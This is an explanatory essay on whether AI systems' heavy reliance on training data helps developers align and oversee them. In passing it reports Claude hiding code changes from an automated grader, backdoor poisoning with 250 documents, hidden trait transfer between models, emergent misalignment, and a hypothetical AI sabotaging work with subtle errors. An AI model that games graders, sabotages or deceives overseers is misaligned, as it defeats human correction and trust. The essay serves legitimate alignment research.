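# Does dependence on large amounts of training data make AI systems easier to align and oversee?

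## How AI systems learn from data and what developers control

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, code and actions on a computer. The companies and institutes that build them collect this training data from the web and elsewhere, filter it, and now generate a good part of it with other models. The amount of data a model needs matters for engineering and cost. It may also matter for safety, because choosing the data is one of the main ways a developer can influence what a model knows and how it behaves.

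Researchers disagree about whether dependence on large amounts of training data makes AI systems easier to align and oversee. Some think it gives developers strong control over a system, and that this control would weaken if systems learned from far less data or kept learning after release. Others expect systems that need less data to be easier to supervise, or doubt that the amount ever mattered. To judge between these views, it helps to know what the data are, when a system learns from each kind, and who chooses them.

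### Tokens and weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains, the model learns how words tend to occur together and uses this to predict the next one. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns the text so far into a prediction. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The training software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next, then shifts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more likely. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers repeated this step 450,000 times in the first stage of training, each time on about 34 million tokens.

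Training produces a set of weights, and the finished model works from these alone. It does not store text like a database and has no access to the original data, according to *How do you use personal data in model training*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A developer who regrets including a document therefore cannot simply delete it from the finished model.

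### The stages of training

Developers train in stages, and each stage usually takes much less data than the one before. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the amounts for Olmo 3, another open model family. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained research models through the same stages at a much smaller scale.

| Tokens used | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
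|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (example conversations and tasks only) |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| Tice and colleagues | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion (example conversations only) |

In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, code, books, scientific papers and other text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Companies that keep their models closed publish less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, lists the amount of text for Claude Opus 5 as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top bracket on the form. It lists web crawls, licensed and private datasets, user data, synthetic text and "acquired physical texts"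 as sources.

At this scale, developers choose data mostly by setting rules for software. The K2 developers ran automatic quality classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents and sorted them into 20 grades. To choose the proportions of web text, code and mathematics, they trained 33 small models on each of three candidate mixes to predict how a full-sized model would score on standard tests. Those tests mainly measured knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so good conduct had little influence on the choice. Some developers do filter for safety at this stage. OpenAI, for example, removed harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, from the data for its gpt-oss models.

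Developers also write pretraining data or have models write it. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 corpus are synthetic, and the team left most of them unchecked. It did not compare the mathematical solutions with reference answers or run the code, reasoning that a wrong answer spoils only a few tokens in a document whose other steps may still be useful. Developers sometimes outsource this work. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that DatologyAI, an outside firm, curated all the pretraining data for Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens, and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it.

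**Midtraining** continues the same exercise on smaller and more carefully chosen material, usually including longer documents, worked reasoning and records of models carrying out tasks. Developers know more about each source at this stage, though they can still miss what the model learns from it. The K2 team generated 2.3 million records of a coding agent at work and deliberately varied the tasks, but the files were always in a folder called /workspace. The model learned to look for that folder, even in tests where the files were elsewhere. On tasks that did not name the folder, it used twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team varied the folders from the fourth part of midtraining onward.

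**Fine-tuning on example conversations** is the first step of post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model trains on requests paired with good responses. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 dealt with safety. People write some of this material. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's list of sources, which includes data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. Much of the rest comes from other models. The K2 team drew many of its demonstrations from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both made by other companies, so the new model could pick up their habits. Developers also try to shape a model's values during post-training. Anthropic (2026) says it post-trains its Claude 5.5 models to behave in ways that fit the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written account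 of how the model should behave.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model instead learns from text it produces itself. The developer supplies tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. The K2 project used 5,600 office tasks, 7,500 reasoning problems, and 15,000 prompts on following instructions and admitting ignorance, as well as sets for web search and tool use. The model attempted each office task 32 times, and the software adjusted the model's weights to favour the attempts that scored above the average for that group.

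The developer's values shape training through the scoring rule. In the K2 exercise on factual questions, a right answer to an answerable question earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.25. If the question is known to have an answer, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever the chance of being right exceeds one in four. This scoring reflects a small judgement about honesty that appears in no training document. But the developer does not choose the model's attempts, and a model can find unwanted ways to score well. In some training exercises, Anthropic observed Claude hiding code changes from the automated grader to pass.

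**Use after release** normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model can still learn from the text it is given, such as a user's instructions or a few worked examples, which researchers call in-context learning. This learning lasts only while the text stays in the context window, the span of tokens the model can process at once. DeepSeek-V4's window holds a million tokens, which is large for a conversation but about one part in 33 million of its pretraining data. The text comes from users, businesses and web pages, and the developer sees little of it in advance. Some conversations become training data for later models. Anthropic, for example, may use chats and coding sessions when users allow it. With continual learning, a model would retain lessons from use much more directly, through stored notes or changes to its weights. *DeepSeek-V4* still lists online learning, the form of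 continual learning in which training continues during use, as a future paradigm.

### Data dependence and sample efficiency

Data dependence is how much training data a system needs to reach a given level of ability. Sample efficiency is how much it learns from each example, so a system with higher sample efficiency is less data dependent.

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as much, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The gap is wider for the largest current training runs. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, at the usual rate of about three quarters of a word per token. That is about 250,000 times the child's 100 million.

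The ratio of a language model's training data to the words a child hears is only a rough comparison, because children also learn from sight, touch and people who respond to them, while models learn subjects that children don't, such as tax law and dozens of programming languages. The amount of data a model needs also depends on the ability it is learning. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. With more data, these models improved acceptably at grammar, but they gained less on word meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

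The amount of data a developer uses is also a poor indication of how much a model needs. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, while a related model less than a tenth its size was trained on about 22 trillion. After midtraining, the larger model still did slightly better on most tests. Bigger models tend to learn more from each token. Researchers describe this and other regularities with scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and the amount of training data.

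### World knowledge, values and choice

It is hard to discuss whether "dependence on data" helps with safety without distinguishing three conditions. A system may need a great deal of data about the world. It may also need a great deal of data about values, meaning what people want and how the system ought to behave. And a developer may choose what the system learns from. Any of these can be true without the others.

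A weather-forecasting network needs decades of measurements but no examples of good conduct, and the atmosphere determines what the measurements contain. The simplest kind of film recommender works from millions of star ratings supplied by its users. Those ratings hold plenty of information about what people like and almost none about the world, since the program need not know what any film is about. In the BabyLM Challenge, a research contest in training models on roughly the amount of language a child hears, the models get little data of any sort, but people still decide what it includes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million and 10 million words for the contest's two standard tracks.

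Today's language models need a lot of data about the world. It is much less clear how much they need about values, since stories, arguments and advice all over the web carry values without anyone having labelled them. A model's need for trillions of tokens therefore doesn't show that its developer controls its values. The values would also have to come from the data, and the developer would have to select the part that matters. Needing more data can even leave a developer with less choice, because a developer who must use most of the web can't leave much of it out, while one whose model needed a thousandth as much text could in principle pick every page.

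### Alignment and oversight

A system is aligned if it has the values its developers intended. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe such a system as "trying to do what a human wants it to do", leaving aside which human. They argue that most current alignment methods work by shaping the training data. Oversight means people can see and correct what a system learns and does. Alignment and oversight can occur separately, since a system might turn out aligned by luck with nobody able to check, or might have bad values that people notice and correct in time.

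The amount of data can affect the two differently. On the side of alignment, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Suppose that a network could fit its training data in two ways: through a complex solution that captures what the developers meant, or through a simpler one that gets some cases wrong. For an idealised learner, each solution has a cost of roughly

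n × L + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error on them, and λ measures its complexity. The learner favours the solution with the lower cost. When n is small, the difference in complexity can outweigh the difference in error, and the simpler, misaligned solution wins. As n grows, n × L grows faster than log n, and the intended solution takes over.

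More data helps here only if it includes cases where the two solutions differ. If both fit the data equally well, the error terms cancel, and the formula favours the simpler solution by a margin that grows with n. Real training only approximates this idealised learner, and how closely is an open question. The paper's more practical warning is that two networks can do equally well on the training data and still behave differently in new situations, so good test results are weak evidence of alignment.

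Large amounts of data are more clearly a burden for oversight. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 86,000 years to get through the pretraining data of the largest K2 model. The 10 million words of the smaller BabyLM track would take about four months of ordinary working weeks. Software can check much of the data, but people then depend on it to flag what matters. People looking at failed tests caught the /workspace habit after training on those records had already begun.

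People outside the companies see far less. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is eight pages long and describes one group of private datasets only as "covering diverse domains and content types". *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 such summaries, many of them vague or incomplete. By its preliminary count, another 46 models had none.

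## The case that heavy data needs help alignment

Developers now have models write much of their training text. In a 2024 essay on synthetic data, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave the most hopeful account of how developers could use this practice to control models. He thinks that most web text is junk and that developers know very little about what is in it. When they have a model write the text instead, they decide what it covers, how difficult it is and when the new model trains on it. A model trained only on such text would have a "life experience" designed by its developers.

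Millidge expects that the developer could then leave out dangerous knowledge and examples of bad behaviour, show the intended values in many situations, refine them by testing, and audit the whole process. He also thinks companies will want to do much of this anyway, because well-made synthetic data improves a model's abilities. Supporters on AI safety forums add that alignment would then cost little extra, since a company already generating trillions of tokens could use some of them to show good conduct.

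### Control over what a model reads

The essay predicted that many models would soon learn from large amounts of synthetic data, and K2 and Trinity Large since have. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) describes training data changing from almost uncurated web pages to specialised material aimed at the skills developers test. He compares the resulting models to a child whose parents have drilled them for one exam since birth.

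Developers who write the instructions for synthetic text may still not know what the text says, because it can go unchecked, as most of K2's did. They also have a reason to select data less carefully for large models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that a small model benefits from careful selection because it has little capacity to waste, while a large one can take in nearly everything and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, less filtered corpus. Companies also train on up to 100 times as much text, relative to a model's size, as would make the best use of the training budget, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The paper's experiments used only small models, so its explanation of what happens at large scale is untested there. If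 it is right, developers of large models already give up some choice over their data to get enough text.

Millidge doesn't treat the need for large amounts of data as an advantage. He expects carefully ordered synthetic lessons to make learning far more sample efficient than it is today. If he is right, models would need less data and their developers would control more of it. The essay is a good argument for controlling models through their training data, but it gives little support to the claim that inefficient learning helps alignment.

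### Leaving things out

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Millidge thinks jailbreaks work because the model learned the behaviour in pretraining, and a short, often superficial period of later training only hid it. A model that had never seen the behaviour would have nothing hidden to bring out, so he concludes that it would be "un-jailbreakable". An attacker with access to the weights could still train the model on examples of the behaviour, but an attacker who already had enough examples to do this would gain little from the model.

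This last step is the only one in the essay that relies on a learner needing many examples. If sample efficiency rises as much as Millidge expects, a handful might be enough, which would make the attacker's task easier.

Millidge's claim is a prediction about models that nobody had built when he made it. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same corpus, with one subject removed for the second model, and then attacking both. If the second model resisted every jailbreak and needed as much data to learn the subject as a newcomer would, that would be strong evidence for the claim, at least on that subject. It would be evidence against the claim if a few examples, or a page pasted into the prompt, brought the behaviour out. Experiments that filter training data have begun to provide such evidence, mainly about dangerous knowledge.

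Dangerous knowledge is probably easier to leave out of training data than deception. The steps for making a particular toxin are specific, and a model that has never seen them may struggle to work them out. Deception is much less specific. A model that can follow a detective novel already understands that people hold false beliefs and that others can cause them, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove that understanding and keep the assistant useful. In forum debates about the essay, critics objected that a system able to reason would rediscover what its makers had left out. One supporter conceded that, if so, omission was only a stopgap against misuse. Another critic pointed out that people want advanced AI partly to make new discoveries, which developers can't filter out in advance.

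Millidge would go beyond omission and teach a model some things that are false. Its training data might describe a software flaw that engineers have already fixed as if it still existed, or say that a working method for reading a model's internal states does not work. A model with bad intentions would try to exploit these supposed weaknesses during testing, and its developers would catch it. This works only if the model cannot check what it was taught against the real world. Many models now search the web as part of their work, where they could find a great deal of accurate text that contradicts the false claims.

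### Showing the intended values

Omitting data doesn't by itself give a model good values. To teach those values, Millidge proposes large datasets that show them applied in many different circumstances. The developer would then test the model in new situations, see where it goes wrong and write more data to correct it.

In a companion essay from the same month, he gives reasons to expect the lessons to carry over. It is usually easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, just as it is easier to check a proof than to find one. People write about values constantly, so a model learns a lot about them by predicting text. And a system that is unsure about an unfamiliar outcome can be cautious and assume it is bad.

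These are better reasons for thinking a model will understand human values than for thinking it will act on them. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* accepts that neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and that this helps a model that acts smart in training keep acting smart elsewhere. The author says this tendency helps less with acting aligned, and does not expect the main problem to be models misunderstanding what their supervisors want. A model could know exactly what people want and pursue something else. More examples of good behaviour might then teach it only what its supervisors like to see, and it could pass the tests that Millidge relies on to refine its values.

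The range of examples matters too. According to *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026), success in a new situation depends on how far and in what way it differs from the training data, not just on whether it does. Showing values in more kinds of situation is therefore an obvious improvement, though it can't cover everything a capable system will meet. Early experiments on teaching values this way have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed how models generalised from later training by first giving them documents about their model spec, the developer's statement of how they should behave. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an effect that faded on tests less like the training documents.

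### Auditing the process

One clear advantage of synthetic data for oversight is that a developer can record which model wrote each document and what instructions it had, which nobody can do for a web crawl.

Reading the documents is a weaker check than it seems. In a summary of the researcher Owain Evans's work, Qureshi describes an experiment in which giving a teacher model a preference for an animal slightly changed the numbers it generated. A student model trained on those numbers partly acquired the preference, though an auditor would have seen only numbers. The effect was strongest when both models descended from the same base model, a model that has been through pretraining only.

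Records of where data came from would help here, because a developer could avoid teachers that are closely related to the student or that have behaved badly. But a company's earlier models are a convenient source of data for its later ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies keep the answers and reasoning from successful reinforcement learning runs and add them to the next model's training. Goals and habits could pass down the same way. Developers choose this data for its correct answers, regardless of the values it expresses, which might limit the inheritance. But in the number experiment, traits passed to the student through data that expressed no values anyone could see.

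### Data and built-in tendencies

All of this assumes that data largely determines a model's values. What a model learns also depends on its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If that bias were strong enough, a developer could choose every training document and still get a system with strange aims.

Several writers on alignment think the data matters much more than the system's design. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that for a sufficiently capable system, the training data and procedure matter more than the hardware, the network design or the method of adjusting weights. It imagines an AI with something like a human childhood, including a loving family and other children to get along with. The essay says most people in the field would probably still predict an alien mind, and it disagrees. One forum contributor extends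 the idea to people and attributes 80 to 90% or more of human values to data, but offers no measurement.

The best measurements concern ability. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* took a representative model design and a public text corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At the largest computing budget, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, while better design reduced it 3.7-fold. But the scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about values. The designs were also similar, all of them networks that learn by predicting text, so the experiment can't show what a very different system would learn from the same corpus.

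*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* addresses the question more directly. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and developers build one by teaching a pretrained model which answers people prefer. The researchers found that reward models differed in how they weighed agency against communion, roughly personal achievement against closeness to others, and they traced the difference to the underlying pretrained models. The difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. This is good evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect on values. It is less encouraging about developers' control over those values, because they choose pretraining data mainly for its effect on ability.

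It is also odd to ask what percentage of a system's behavior comes from its data, since a learner needs both data and an inductive bias to generalize beyond the examples it has seen. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a simple and dangerous solution may fit the training data as well as the intended one. That worry applies even if data accounts for most of the behavior, because the inductive bias determines what the system does in cases the data leaves open, and these are likely to be the ones nobody thought to write about.

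### Can a few examples change a slow learner?

Most of Millidge's argument would hold for a learner that needed very little data, but a separate argument depends on needing a lot. If a system must see many examples before it learns anything, a few stray examples can't give it a new aim. Values it learned from trillions of tokens should then survive accidents, attacks and later training on other things.

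An argument by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, supports part of this. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that language models get nearly all their ability, and much of their good behaviour, from imitating human text. People who are kind in writing are usually not preparing to betray someone, and a model that imitates them learns the same pattern. A system that learned only from rewards would not learn it, and would treat what it saw of people as facts to use in pursuit of its reward. If Byrnes is right, a developer who followed Millidge and kept real human text away from a model would have to make sure that the synthetic text taught it the same good behaviour.

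Byrnes illustrates how much comes from imitation in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Suppose an untrained model has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task, that pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and that reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Counting each doubling of the chance as one bit, the contributions are

pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

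reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

The numbers are invented, but the imbalance has a real basis. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Toby Ord estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its weights for each token of training data. At that rate, a model could take up to 300,000 bits from 100,000 tokens of text. A task attempt of the same length, graded only as pass or fail, would supply at most one bit.

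Later training may still change a model's aims, because changing an aim may take very few bits. A commenter on Byrnes's post noted that pretraining fills a model with facts that have no bearing on alignment, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, whereas a complete reinforcement learning program fits in 500 lines. Byrnes largely accepted the point. He knows of no way to calculate how quickly reinforcement learning dilutes a model's niceness, and he thinks the modest amount used so far has already caused visible problems.

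Millidge's own later work complicates the argument from slowness. Millidge (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, observes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, when ten steps of pretraining would achieve almost nothing. His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that pretraining supplies information about everything, most of it irrelevant to any one task, while the single bit from a pass or fail concerns exactly what the developer is rewarding. Reinforcement learning can work this way because pretraining has already brought the model close to what is wanted. A small change to the weights can also make a large difference to behaviour. So a model that learns a language very slowly from nothing can still change very quickly once it has learned it. Small amounts of data can matter in pretraining too.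 Harvey (2025), in *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*, reports an Anthropic study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes.

Models do have some inertia, but it favours whatever they learned most about. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) measures how well a model has learned a dataset by how far it can compress it. When further training disturbs the model, it loses less of this compression on larger datasets, so it keeps more of its pretraining and forgets more of its alignment training. The effect grew with the size of the model and of its pretraining corpus, although the researchers lacked the resources to check it across the whole of training. Olmo 3's pretraining data was about 130 times the size of its post-training data, which suggests how large the imbalance can be. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based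 Sample Selection* (2026) describes a related finding that models trained on more examples of good behaviour did better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. This inertia would help a developer who had put the intended values into the bulk of the pretraining corpus, as Millidge recommends, but it works against one who leaves them until post-training.

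## The case for efficient learners, and the case that quantity is not what matters

Developers still do much of their value training in post-training, where somebody has to judge what the model does. Human judgements cost far more than web text. If a model needed fewer of them, its developers could take more care over each one. This is the main reason to expect efficient learners to be easier to align and oversee. Some researchers doubt that the amount of data makes either task much easier or harder, because a dataset of any size can fit more than one set of values.

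### Human judgement as costly data

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, worked out what would follow if machine learning came to need much less data. They wrote f(d) for the performance a system reaches with an amount of data d. They assumed that more data always improves performance but that, past some point, each addition helps less. When data efficiency (another name for sample efficiency) rises, the system performs as if it had more data than it really has:

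f(d) becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) > d

In the simplest versions, g(d) is either d + c, as when a model carries over knowledge from an earlier dataset, or a × d, as when someone picks more informative examples.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 examples and data efficiency rises tenfold. The developer's old performance now takes only 10,000 examples, so people who never had 100,000 can reach it. Tucker and colleagues call this the access effect. If the developer keeps using all 100,000 examples, it gets a system that would once have needed a million, which they call the performance effect. The access effect makes misuse easier. Tucker and colleagues note that a deepfake system that needed thousands of hours of video would do much less harm than one that needed 32 frames. But defenders would get better tools as well, so the paper leaves the net effect on misuse open.

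The paper describes human oversight and feedback as "a particularly costly type of data". Some safety methods direct people's attention to the cases where it is most useful. Others train a model of what people approve of and use it to supervise the main system. Both are limited by how many judgements people can supply, so they become more practical as the number needed falls. The paper makes this argument in one short paragraph and reports no measurements to support it.

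More efficient learning improves oversight only if developers use some of the gain to check their data more carefully. If they use all of it to improve performance, the system becomes more capable but each example gets no more scrutiny. Tucker and colleagues suggest that developers might pay doctors or lawyers to label data if each label became more valuable, but they leave open whether it would. That depends partly on how developers use the gain. If efficiency rises tenfold and a developer cuts its dataset to a tenth, one more label improves the system ten times as much as before, and an expensive expert may be worth the money. A developer who keeps the whole dataset has already made the easy improvements. If error falls with the 0.3 power of the data, close to what some scaling laws give, one more label then improves the system only about half as much as before.

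### What a review budget buys

Suppose a company has $10 million to spend on reviewing a model's answers. It could buy 10 million judgements at $1 each or 10,000 at $1,000 each. A dollar pays for two minutes of work at $30 an hour, enough time to say which of two answers reads better. A thousand dollars pays for five hours from a specialist at $200 an hour, who could run the code and look up the citations, or for an hour each from five specialists who then compare their findings. The company couldn't afford this kind of care for a model that needed 10 million judgements, because it would cost $10 billion.

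Whether it is better to buy the careful judgements depends on what kind of mistakes reviewers make. If each cheap reviewer is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority view of 101 reviewers is almost always right. But if 70% of reviewers prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one, the majority is almost always wrong, and more judgements only train the model more strongly to flatter. Alignment researchers worry most about shared mistakes like this, because these mistakes reward a model for misleading people and probably become more common as the model's work gets harder to judge.

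*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of work at Google, describes how researchers replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts, collected over five or six rounds. The experts mainly labeled borderline cases that the model had trouble classifying. For a model with 3.25 billion weights, agreement with the experts was 55 to 65% higher after training on the expert labels than after training on the crowd labels. For the same total spending, each expert label could have cost 220 to 400 times as much as a crowd label. But the model only had to learn to tell categories apart, which is a much narrower task than learning to behave as an assistant.

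In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried something closer to that. Developers usually collect all the comparisons between answers before they train the reward model and then the language model. This team updated both models after every 64 comparisons and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a model with 9 billion weights did as well as one trained in the usual way on 200,000. They extrapolate that the gain would reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

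In this experiment, a larger model trained on real human feedback took the place of people, both making the choices and judging the results. The experiment measures how quickly a language model can learn one judge's preferences, whether or not those preferences are good. If the judge favored flattering answers, the efficient method would teach flattery with a tenth of the data. The developer also has less control over the data in advance, because the training software selects the comparisons during training.

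The data savings may be smaller for reward models, which judge other models' outputs. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen comparisons outperformed models trained on 60,000, but reward models needed 40,000 similarly well-chosen comparisons to match those trained on the full dataset. The reward model result is less encouraging for developers who want an automated overseer, since an overseer has to judge well.

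The language models in these experiments had already learned from huge amounts of text before anyone taught them preferences. The few judgements may have been enough only because the models had learned so much in pretraining. The evidence therefore supports making value training more efficient, but it doesn't show that a system that learned everything from little data would be easier to oversee.

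### How many judgements will be needed?

One researcher argued on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that developers should try to work out how much human data alignment will need in the long run. If it needs a lot, they will have to delegate the work to a large workforce, check its quality and guard against people who insert errors on purpose. With very little data, many people could examine each example, and the public might even help choose the examples.

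The post gives reasons to expect that teaching models what people want will take little data, and reasons to expect that it will take a lot. Larger models with more pretraining learn new tasks from fewer examples. Once a model understands what it means to act as people intend, telling it to do so takes very little information. But reinforcement learning from scratch can take tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master a simple video game. People will also want models to do harder and more specialised work, which leaves more to specify. A developer could reduce the data needed by telling the model how the evaluation works, but a model that knew this could exploit the evaluation more easily.

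One commenter hoped to need no more than a few hundred hours of human feedback. The author replied that existing systems already used thousands of hours, and that companies could probably afford to spend more than 1% of their training costs on alignment. That would pay for a lot of careful review, so the cost of human judgement may be a looser limit than the $10 million example suggests.

Another forum contributor took the case for efficiency to an extreme, imagining an AI as sample efficient as a human child. Suppose a company had a virtual copy of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain at age five, running at ten times normal speed, and had to raise him into an adult who tried to do what people wanted. For $10 million, the company could hire a hundred teachers for him for a year, at $100,000 each. He would live through ten years in that time, but the teachers could still spend three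 or four hours on him for every hour he was awake.

The contributor expected this to work reasonably well only until the pupil's work became too hard to check. If the adult von Neumann gave advice on building an atomic bomb, his teachers might not be able to tell whether he had included subtle errors to sabotage the project. Needing few examples makes it practical to check each one carefully, but this doesn't help with examples nobody can check.

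The comparison with a child also depends on children's motives, not just their sample efficiency. A copy of a child's brain would include whatever makes children want affection and care what their parents think. An AI could learn from as few examples as a child but lack these motives, in which case a hundred patient teachers might teach it mainly how to please teachers.

### What small datasets leave out

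Suppose a certain situation comes up once in 100,000 requests. A random sample of 10 million judgements would include about a hundred cases of it, but a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of including none. Tucker and colleagues see this as a drawback of efficient learners. Developers who need a large dataset to get good performance will collect more rare cases, while those who can do well with a small one may release a system that wasn't trained on any. Testing may not reveal the gap, because developers often test on the data they have, which lacks the same cases.

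They recommend adding unusual cases deliberately, especially to evaluations. This would be cheap for a company that already pays for careful review. A hundred judgements on the rare situation, at $1,000 each, would cost 1% of the $10 million budget and cover as many cases of it as the large random sample does. But the company has to think of the situation first. A large random sample has the advantage that it can contain situations nobody thought of, although a reviewer with two minutes per answer may not notice what is unusual about them.

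### Why more data may not settle a system's values

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post objected that many different models can reach the same score on any given training data, and that some of them will be bad.

The Bayesian formula from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues shows how this can happen. After n examples, a solution with average error L and complexity λ has a score of about n × L + λ × log n, and the learner favors the solution with the lowest score. The score is roughly the negative natural logarithm of the weight the learner gives to solutions of that kind, so a solution that scores 10 lower is about 22,000 times as probable.

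Imagine three solutions. Solution A is simple and slightly inaccurate, with an error 0.01 above the minimum and a complexity of 10. Solution B is what the developers intended. It has no excess error, and its complexity is 100. Solution C also fits every example but is wrong elsewhere, and its complexity is 50. Leaving out the minimum error, which all three share, the costs are:

| Examples | A: simple, slightly inaccurate | B: intended | C: fits the data, wrong elsewhere |
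|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 192 | 921 | 461 |
| 104,000 | 1,156 | 1,155 | 578 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,138 | 1,382 | 691 |

If A and B were the only possibilities, the learner would switch from A to B when n / log n reached 90 / 0.01, or 9,000, which happens at about 104,000 examples. But with C available, it switches from A to C at about 43,000 examples and never reaches B, however much data of the same kind it sees.

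Developers can rule out C by including examples that it gets wrong. Suppose C has an error of 5 on each of these and none on the rest. If they make up one example in 10,000, B overtakes C after about 1.4 million examples. If they make up one in 100, B overtakes C after about 9,100. The learner has seen about 140 of the examples that C gets wrong in the first case and about 90 in the second. On this account, the number of examples that separate good values from bad ones matters far more than the size of the dataset. A company with 10,000 expert judgements could easily include 90 such examples, while one with trillions of unread tokens might have none. Either company would need to know or guess how C goes wrong.

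Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the intended values to be a more complex solution than a shortcut, because those values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions that a shortcut can ignore. They add that companies often compress finished models to run on phones or robots, giving up some accuracy for simplicity, which could make shortcuts more of a problem.

The formula only approximates real training, but the paper cites an experiment in which small networks learning a statistical task moved from a simpler solution to a more complex and accurate one, as the theory would suggest. The simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training data. Simplicity can therefore help or hinder a developer, depending on whether the intended behaviour is simple.

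An experiment with language models gives more direct evidence that a model's built-in tendencies determine which solution it learns. Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can instead learn a narrow solution, misbehaving only on the task it was trained on, if a penalty is added to the training. Without the penalty, models learned the general solution, which was more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad effect, so developers can't yet count on knowing which solution a model will learn.

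A system that learns from a few examples has to fill in the rest from what it already knows or from its inductive bias. One forum contributor sees this as good news, since a system that fills large gaps between examples correctly is doing what alignment requires in unfamiliar situations. But researchers usually measure sample efficiency on tests of ability, so a learner could fill the gaps correctly in physics and badly in ethics and still score as very efficient.

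### Whether abilities or values carry over further

Researchers have argued for years about whether an AI system's capabilities or its alignment "generalises further", meaning which holds up better in situations far from its training data.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI systems' capabilities will generalise further than their alignment. He expects that some future system will become very good at fields such as bioengineering without much training in them, as humans reached the moon without evolving to build rockets. He argues that systems can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning from many different tasks, so many kinds of training make them more competent. A competent system could have almost any goal, and nothing pushes its goals towards human ones as strongly. He predicts that methods which seemed to make a system safe,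 such as training it to accept being switched off, will fail at about the time its abilities start to improve rapidly.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than the goal of having descendants. When people became clever enough to separate sex from reproduction, they invented condoms. Selection acted on a huge number of lives over a very long period without giving people the goal it favoured, which counts against the idea that enough data will fix a system's aims. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the problem. Critics argue that learning within a single lifetime is a closer match for training an AI, and that people do not usually grow up to care only about the reward signals in their brains.

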